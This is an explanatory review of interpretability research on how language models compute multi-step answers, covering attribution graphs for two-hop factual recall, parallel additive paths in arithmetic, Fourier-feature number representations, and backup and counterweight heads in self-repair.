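Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by fixing its activations at a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals. As the graph implies, the two chains contribute different things, and disturbing one has little effect on the other.

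A second experiment targeted the middle step. The researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features in place of the Texas ones. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with other places, but had to inject the features more strongly when the place was not a US state.

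The Sacramento result is strong evidence that the middle step affects the answer. The prompt still said "Dallas", and neither California nor Sacramento appeared in it. If the Texas features were a by-product that the rest of the model did not use, replacing them would not have produced Sacramento. The change in the final answer is also stronger evidence than changes in neighbouring features. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their method of intervening nearly guarantees that changing one feature will alter the features directly connected to it, so the informative effects are those further along.

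These experiments don't show how much the direct path contributes. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakens both the direct and two-step paths, so the effect can't be divided between them. In the California swap, the "Dallas" features stayed active and their direct connections still favoured "Austin". The model output "Sacramento" anyway, but the researchers had suppressed the Texas features and chosen the strength of the California ones, so the result isn't a fair comparison of the two paths.

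They also don't show whether the direct path would be enough by itself. To test this, one would remove "Texas", leave "Dallas" alone and see whether the model still answers "Austin". But setting the Texas features to a negative value does more than remove them. It also pushes the model away from "Austin", so a wrong answer might reflect that push and not a weak direct path. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often have to use negative values because setting features to zero doesn't change the output enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The rest could include direct paths, but it could equally be other Texas features that the replacement model missed.

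A fair comparison would need two more interventions. The first would set the Texas features to zero, including any that the replacement model failed to capture, while keeping "Dallas" active. The second would remove "Dallas" but hold "Texas" at its normal value, so that any drop in the score of "Austin" would measure the direct path.

### The same kind of question in open models

The weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku are not public, but other researchers have looked for the same steps in open models. *ADAG* (2026) examined how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It groups the model's own MLP neurons, so its results don't depend on a replacement model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this is practical because neurons can describe a computation as sparsely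 as the features of sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into interpretable parts.

Intervening on a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at a probability of 52.7%, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. These alternatives resemble those in Haiku, since Atlanta is a state capital and "Oklahoma" may be the start of "Oklahoma City". Intervening on several weaker groups left "Austin" at 95% to 97%. Intervening on a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, which matches Haiku's switch to answers that are not capitals. But the label "Dallas Texas" covers both the city and the state, so this test can't distinguish a direct path from a mediated one either.

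Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, extended the case to 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. They traced Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to make a graph for each question, then had another language model, GPT-5 mini, describe the features and sort them into groups. GPT-5 mini found a group for the middle step in 97 of the graphs. When the researchers checked the other three by hand, two had features for the middle step that GPT-5 mini had not grouped, and the third had none.

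The intervention results are more convincing than the count, because GPT-5 mini's input included each question and Gemma's three most likely answers, which strongly hinted at what to look for. Setting the middle-step features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. Setting features to zero is also a milder intervention than forcing them to negative values, as in the Haiku experiments. The effect appeared both on questions that Gemma answered correctly and on those it got wrong, so a model can represent the right state and still name the wrong city.

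*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model goes straight from a city to its country's capital or identifies the country first. Its prompts give pairs such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra." and end with a new city. They never name a country or say that the second city is a capital, so the model has to infer the task as well as the answer. Gemma-2-27B, a larger version of the same model, became accurate when given 20 such pairs.

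The test used two prompts with different tasks. One might pair cities with capitals and end with "Birmingham", so the answer is "London". The other might pair universities with telephone codes and end with EPFL, a Swiss university, so the answer is 41. The researchers ran the model on both prompts and copied the output of two attention heads in one layer from the second run into the first. If these heads carried the finished answer, the copied output should push the model towards a telephone code. If they carried the country, it should push the model towards the Swiss capital, Bern.

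The result supported the idea that the heads carry information about the country. Across many prompts, the capital of the copied country entered the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time and became the top answer more than 40% of the time. Before the copying, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The heads became more important as the number of example pairs grew. Gemma-2-2B had a weaker and noisier version of the circuit and was much less accurate. Because the capital of the copied country did not become the top answer in many trials, other components probably carried information about the original country or its capital, though we can't tell from the experiment whether they did so by a direct path.

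### Answers that need an unspoken concept

The evidence so far comes from questions chosen because they have a middle step. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) also compared these questions with tasks that might not need a middle step. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

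Their method looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ measures how a small change to the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final state at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. Combined with the unembedding matrix, it gives one direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. The logit lens is the special case with no correction for how later layers transform the stream. Only a few of the Jacobian lens directions are strongly active at once. Sparse combinations of them form the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

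Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measure how much of the stream lies along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swap the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. This changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle concepts took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%, so the model seems to represent "spider" before it has computed the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8",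 both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In a further test on 90 prompts, the researchers built a representation of the middle concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part was only about 10% to 15% of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part worked in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, who are outside Anthropic, review the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their collection includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Nanda leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

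Chains can also have more than one middle step. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens first showed 21 about 71% of the way through the layers, then 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these depths matter for the result. This is one example, but it shows the kind of ordered computation that Csordás and colleagues found little sign of in Llama.

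Gurnee and colleagues gave a model four tasks using short passages whose language was never named, and swapped the language in the J-space. For example, when they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Across eight passages, answers to the first two tasks followed the swap on essentially every trial, while results on the other two hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the lens output about equally often in all four tasks. Finding a concept inside a model therefore does not prove that the answer depends on it. The features for Texas, for example, would have been weak evidence without the California swap.

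Sometimes the concept appears only when a task requires it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the line at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared, and exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the exchange changed the answer from "F" to "S". The same exchange didn't change the line breaks. The results were similar over 11 passages.

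The last comparison comes closest to testing whether a direct path is enough. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens, so as not to delete the answer itself. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers. Its scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text hardly changed. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

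Few correct answers survived the ablation, which suggests that the direct paths were too weak without the middle step, at least on these two-step questions. However, the ablation removed up to ten concepts per position, and the direct paths may also have relied on some of them.

The results on factual recall make this worry more serious. Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve the J-space. Yet after the same ablation, Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test in which the model has to produce the answer itself. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space also changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent of France, although those questions name the country and take only one step. So the J-space doesn't cleanly separate two-step questions from one-step ones,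 and the collapse on two-step questions may be partly due to damage to the recall of individual facts.

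## Partial answers computed in parallel and added together

In the Dallas example, "Austin" had the highest logit because "Texas" and "say a capital" both raised it. Paths can even produce the right word when no single path gives it the highest logit, because the output depends only on the summed logits.

Suppose a model has to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and two paths add these invented amounts to the logits of three words:

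| Source | basketball | football | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path from "plays the sport of" | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Path from "Michael Jordan" | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 4 |

One path gives its highest score to "football" and the other to "NBA", but "basketball" has the highest total because it is the only word whose score both paths raise. After softmax, "basketball" has a probability of about 67%, compared with 24% for "NBA" and 9% for "football".

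### Additive recall of facts

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) argues that models recall facts mainly by adding together partial answers computed in parallel. It counts a computation as additive if several components each raise the logit of the correct answer, the components differ in which other words they raise, and their sum favours the correct answer even if the individual components don't. The second condition excludes a model that only becomes more confident by adding the same contribution twice.

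In earlier research, Meng and colleagues had found that early MLPs look up facts about a subject and store them at its last token. A model processing "The Colosseum" therefore retrieves information about Italy and Rome before it reaches the question. Geva and colleagues had suggested that later components then extract only the requested fact.

To see what the later components do, Chughtai and colleagues studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model, on a small set of handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They kept the prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten highest logits (usually it was the highest). For each prompt they also listed other facts about the subject, such as "Rome", and other answers of the requested kind, such as "Spain". Because a head's output is a sum over positions, the researchers could divide its direct effect on each logit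 between the subject's tokens and those of the relation, "is in the country of". They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. One such head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
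- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many answers of the requested kind, with no particular preference for the correct one.
- Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation, and they promote the correct answer more than others of its kind.
- MLPs at the last position promote many answers of the requested kind, much as relation heads do.

This explains why wrong answers of both types, such as "Rome" and "Spain", also rank highly in the model's output. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that these errors do little harm, because softmax exaggerates differences between logits. If both paths in the invented table were twice as strong, the probability of "basketball" would rise from 67% to 87%, even though the paths would also promote "football" and "NBA" twice as much.

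They also speculate that models may work like this because adding up several simple circuits takes fewer successive steps than running one precise circuit. Their toy example is a model that has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the answers, or one circuit could add 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another could add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant could subtract 1.5. The total is then positive only for multiples of 6. For example, it is 0.5 for 12 but −0.5 for 8 and 9.

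The paths in Pythia are less independent than in the toy example. The relation sometimes affects subject heads indirectly, by changing how strongly they attend to the subject. Patching the most important relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that these heads do not depend on the subject. Preliminary results indicate that this is less true of larger models.

If models add up evidence from several sources, a common way of finding circuits will miss some of those sources. Wang and colleagues gave a model sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A path that adds 3 to both logits leaves this difference unchanged. Researchers can therefore use this measurement to find what makes the model favor one name over the other, but not what makes it predict a name at all.

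Ameisen and colleagues later found a similar arrangement when they traced their 18-layer test model on "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completes with "basketball" with 65% probability. In the attribution graph, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, including football. Another runs from the name to features about basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Features for the name and for the sport also have direct edges to "basketball".

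Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other group. One would expect this of parallel paths, since if one group were a later stage of the other, suppressing the earlier group would have disabled both. But the paths may be less independent than they look, because the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during the intervention. It therefore could not show whether "sport" affects how strongly the heads attend to "Jordan", the kind of indirect dependence that Chughtai and colleagues reported for some subject heads.

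### Three paths from 36 + 59 to 95

Arithmetic is a useful test of the additive pattern because researchers can check every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=". To work out what each feature does, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activation on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and one that depends on the last digits as a regular pattern of dots.

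The graph has three main paths:

- The low-precision path starts from features for the rough size of each number, such as "about 30" and "about 59", and leads to a feature for sums near 92.
- The medium-precision path starts from features for the numbers themselves and helps to narrow down the estimate.
- The last-digit path starts from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" and leads to "the sum ends in 5".

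Together, the estimate and the last digit then activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs "95". The estimate only has to narrow the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because exactly one of them ends in 5. A range of 80 to 99 would be too wide, since both 85 and 95 would fit. No path has to carry a one from the units to the tens, because an estimate of about 92 is already in the nineties.

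The last-digit path needs an extra step in the middle, because a feature only adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Let $u(a)$ be the contribution from the first number's last digit, $v(b)$ the contribution from the second number's last digit, and $\theta$ the threshold. The feature is active when $u(a) + v(b) - \theta$ is positive. For any such feature,

$$[u(6)+v(9)-\theta] + [u(7)+v(8)-\theta] = [u(6)+v(8)-\theta] + [u(7)+v(9)-\theta]$$

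because both sides contain the same terms. A feature for sums ending in 5 has to be active for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, so both brackets on the left must be positive. Then at least one bracket on the right is positive too, and the feature is wrongly active for 6 + 8 = 14 or for 7 + 9 = 16. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It means that no feature can detect a sum in general directly from the two digits.

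A feature for one pair of digits avoids the problem. If $u(6)$ and $v(9)$ are 1, all other contributions are 0 and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only for 6 + 9. The model can then combine this feature with those for 7 + 8 and other pairs to detect any sum ending in 5. The researchers found such features and call them lookup table features. Lindsey and colleagues compare them to the one-digit addition table that many people know by heart.

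### What happens when a digit is suppressed

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by forcing groups of features to negative values, as in the Dallas experiments. Inhibiting the last-digit features of either number weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact. Inhibiting the low-precision features weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. The two kinds of information are thus largely separate until late in the computation.

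The model answered 98 when the researchers suppressed "ends in 6" and 91 when they suppressed "ends in 9". If the model had added the remaining digit to itself, that would explain only the first result, since 9 + 9 ends in 8 but 6 + 6 ends in 2. A random last digit would also match about one time in ten. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking this "numerology" with a grain of salt.

Both answers keep the 9 in the tens place, which supports the claim that the other paths supply the approximate size. It is much less clear what the last-digit path computes after such a disturbance. The negative values may themselves have distorted the result.

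Replacing one lookup feature with another had a more predictable effect. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and the model predicts that year. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 features with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the addition table implies. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45.

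In such texts, the model has to determine that it should add, and which numbers to add, before it can use these features. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it does so. Word problems may involve a similar first step. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that models first form an abstract representation of the required operation and then carry it out. In longer calculations, the same lookup features supply intermediate results, though they also push the model to output them immediately.

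### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it doesn't match the attribution graph. When the researchers traced the answer "95" in the same conversation, they found the features they had seen before, which compute an estimate and a last digit in parallel.

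The paper attributes the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. The model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed the circuits that add numbers through a separate process, so the two need not agree. The model's description is therefore poor evidence about its internal computation, even though it describes a valid way to add.

Language models may still use something like a carry, since an attribution graph captures only part of the computation and two-digit sums are an easy case. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises research by Wen and colleagues on ten-digit additions, where wrong answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

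### A bag of rules or a set of dials

Researchers disagree about whether a model that adds this way is following an algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that it isn't. They tested Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and reported detailed results for Llama3-8B. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer in those MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules they had defined in advance.

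For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons implement different rules, such as responding when the first number is even. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest logit because many of these rules promote it and few promote any particular alternative. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work in no particular order and each is unreliable by itself.

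They tested the idea by ablating all the neurons that follow one kind of rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The model often still answered correctly because the remaining rules promoted the right answer, though paths that take over after damage could also have helped. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy more. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer reduced it almost to zero.

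The model's errors also fit the idea that partial answers are added together. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong matched more rules on average, but the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly smaller on those problems. The combined strength of the rules therefore seems to matter more than their number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described a more orderly process in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number $a$ approximately as

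$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]$$

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine values in the residual stream. The waves are called Fourier features, after the method of describing a pattern as a sum of waves.

Each period works like a clock dial. On a dial with ten positions, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Adding them moves the hand nine positions on from 6, past the top to 5, the last digit of the sum. On a dial with 100 positions, the hand ends at 95. Neighbouring numbers on that dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbours on the ten-position dial are 36 degrees apart, but 85 and 95 share a position. As in Haiku, the large dial provides an estimate of the sum and the small one provides its last digit.

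To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the residual stream at that number with the helix's nine-value approximation of the state for the correct number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21. Copying the full state for the correct number raised it by 8.34, and the best general-purpose nine-value summary raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore preserves most of what the model needs for addition. It did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

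In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) bring both numbers to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how MLPs 14 to 18 build this helix. Adding the vectors for two dial positions does not add their angles, so this step has to be nonlinear. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identity that expresses $\cos(a+b)$ through products of the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$. It might instead use features for pairs of inputs, like those in Haiku.

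### Where the two accounts agree

The two studies agree on more than their titles suggest. Both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that a few heads collect the numbers and later MLPs do most of the calculation. They also describe neurons with similar responses. Suppose a neuron's input varies with the sum as a wave of period 10, peaking at 5, 15, 25 and so on. If its threshold is high enough, the neuron is active only when the sum ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the wave in the neuron's input, while Nikankin and colleagues would describe the rule for when it is active. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that match such rules and note that some also resemble the wave-like neurons.

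Researchers still disagree about how much the waves explain. Nikankin and colleagues think they are only part of a larger mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the dials may be one method among several, partly because the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, which these waves cannot describe, and this suggests that the dials are not the whole mechanism.

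Other evidence points to a mechanism more general than a collection of separate rules. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, for example, the model would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. The study isolated 28 neurons that write the relevant Fourier features. Using one mechanism across several domains suggests a reusable procedure rather than memorised answers, though the result comes from one model.

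Most plausibly, models have a common format for numbers that many imprecise neurons read from and write to, though the details probably vary. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models generally learn Fourier features, but that whether these features separate numbers cleanly depends on the training data, architecture, tokenizer and training algorithm. The tokenizer matters because the models in both older studies read a number like 226 as a single token, while Gemma-2-9B reads each digit as its own token and so needs some additional way to combine the digits.

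*Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* is more sceptical. It argues that models learn the simplest available mappings from a few input digits to one output digit, rather than really computing. The lookup feature for 6 + 9 is such a mapping, but it works for any two numbers with those endings, and together with an estimate it can determine the whole answer. Whether to call this pattern matching or computation seems partly a choice of words.

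### Inputs that meet only at the output

An intermediate value such as "the sum ends in 5" explains an answer only if later components use it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this in a task with an exact formula. They trained small ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ gives the position of the digit, counting from 0 on the right:

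$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 10$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 10 gives 25.5, which rounds down to 25. Dividing 25 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, the tens digit of 255. The three trained models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were absent from the training data.

The models appeared to follow these steps. At the position of $D$, linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a model's activations, recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and $N/B^D$ nearly as well. This would suggest that the model calculates the quotient there and passes it on to the positions where it writes the answer.

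To check, Darade and Thorat replaced everything that the output positions read from the $D$ position with values from another prompt. Using a prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer, although it should have if the output positions were reading the quotient. When the other prompt differed only in $D$, the models gave that prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore read the value of $D$ from this position and did not use the quotient that was also there.

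The researchers then searched for a small set of attention connections that could perform the task on its own. The models still reached 93.4% accuracy using about 20% of the candidate connections. In these circuits, $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel to the output positions by mostly separate routes and combine only there. The three models, trained from different random starting points, had almost the same arrangement.

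The probes were misleading partly because some of the quantities could be read from untrained models with random weights. Darade and Thorat attribute this to the architecture, the tokenization and the structure of the data. Probes can therefore recover a quantity that the model never learned to compute for the task.

These separate routes differ from the paths in factual recall. The phrase "plays the sport of" favours some answers over others on its own, so the model can add its contribution to the logits. Knowing only that $D$ is 1 gives little indication of the digit, so the output positions must combine the three inputs nonlinearly. Darade and Thorat did not work out how, and they leave open the possibility that this last stage follows some structured arithmetic of its own.

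Their models were also small and trained for a single task, so large language models may well pass intermediate values along. The citation experiment in Haiku suggests that they do, because replacing the features for 6 + 9 changed the year the model predicted.

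## Backup paths and opposing paths

Some paths contribute little to an answer until another path fails, and others make the correct answer less likely even when the model still gives it. Much of the evidence about both comes from one type of sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary".

### How GPT-2 small picks the name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The right answer is the name that occurs only once, and the paper identified 26 heads that together apply this rule. At the second "John", a few heads detect that the name has appeared before. Other heads bring this information to the last position, where it makes a group of heads called the name movers attend less to "John". They attend mostly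 to "Mary" and copy it towards the output.

The researchers checked the copying by passing the representations of many names through each name mover's weights. The original name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases.

Two other groups of heads didn't fit this simple account. Backup name movers copy the name to the output mainly when the regular name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating the regular name movers, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they write the opposite of what a name mover would, which lowers the logit for "Mary". The two negative name movers are heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the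 layer and then the head, both counted from 0).

### Measuring self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, later components receive a different input and may change their own outputs. Self-repair is the part of the damage that these changes undo. It is the difference between the component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit without passing through later components, and its total effect, which is how far the logit falls when the component is ablated. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", but removing it lowers that logit by only 1:

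$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect} = 3 - 1 = 2$$

Self-repair also occurs in ordinary text. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a predicted word. The word's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the amount those components had contributed.

If self-repair is complete, the total effect is zero and an important component looks useless. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to a logit whenever its input exceeds 1, and two paths each supply an input of 2. Removing either path leaves the neuron active and the logit unchanged, but removing both lowers the logit by 3. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because each cause would have been enough by itself. Oskin searched for sets of components that were sufficient to produce the predicted word. In about half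 of the predictions where the search succeeded, more than one set could produce the word on its own, which is a sign of overdetermination.

A backup can be hidden even more completely. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a model in which the main path's signal $q$ is 1 when that path is present and 0 when it is absent, and the backup's activation $a$ is normally 1. Together they add

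$$[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,]\,w$$

to the logits, where $w$ is a fixed contribution. With the main path present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does. With the main path absent, the bracket equals $a$, so the backup supplies the whole contribution. In the undamaged model, changing $a$ slightly or setting it to zero has no effect, just as it would have none if the component were irrelevant to the task. Gong and colleagues conclude that a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone can all fail to reveal a backup.

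Ablating components together would reveal it, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

### Early explanations

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when one was cut off. They observed it between whole layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. They also found that late MLPs partly cancel what earlier components wrote, and called this erasure.

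*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) identified two self-repair mechanisms that need no backup path. One involves LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head can make the stream smaller, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which increases the contribution of everything that remains. If the divisor falls by 10%, each remaining contribution grows by about 11%.

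The other mechanism is anti-erasure. In the earlier example, the head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary". Suppose a few later MLP neurons respond to that output by subtracting 2. When a researcher removes the head, these neurons have nothing to cancel, so they stop subtracting. The logit falls by 1, exactly as it would if a backup had added 2. The size of the repair therefore doesn't show whether a backup added more or the neurons subtracted less. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

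### Do backups switch on after damage?

Two studies from 2026 give competing accounts of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues describe them as a dormant branch that becomes active when the three main name mover heads fail. They ablated each of the other 141 heads with and without those three in place, and ranked the heads by how much their effect on the output grew when the three were missing. A randomly chosen backup from the eight already documented ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. For the best method they tried that examines only the undamaged model, the figure was 67%.

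When the researchers removed the three name movers, the margin (the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name) fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response supports the correct answer. This loss is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, presumably because other components compensated in turn.

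The response was specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth. Removing the 16 best matches did not expose the backups, and the ranking did no better than chance. Holding the LayerNorm divisors fixed made the backups stand out more clearly, so rescaling can't explain the result.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate already respond to the main signal in the undamaged model, and that ablation only changes the size of that signal, so no backup needs to switch on. To test this, they varied the signal in steps. In their main experiments, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each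 model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict.

The researchers set these neurons to values on a scale called the dose, $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value for the statement, −1 is its value for the partner, and 0 is halfway between. On this scale, ablating a neuron by setting it to zero can be mild on one prompt and extreme on another. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the true statement and −2 on the false one. For the true statement, a dose of 0 sets the neuron to 1, so setting it to zero is a dose of −1/3, slightly past the halfway point. If the two activations were 4 and 2, setting it to zero would be a dose of −3, far outside the normal range.

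For each later component $r$, Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much it contributed to the correct verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which contributes less as the main signal gets stronger. For example, a hypothetical component with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -0.3$ contributes 0.2 in the undamaged model and 0.5 at the neutral dose. To a researcher who compared only those two states, it would look like a backup becoming active, although the component follows the same rule throughout.

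Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. This proportion may be unusual, because the researchers chose components that write words related to truth and falsehood. After fitting the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, they measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

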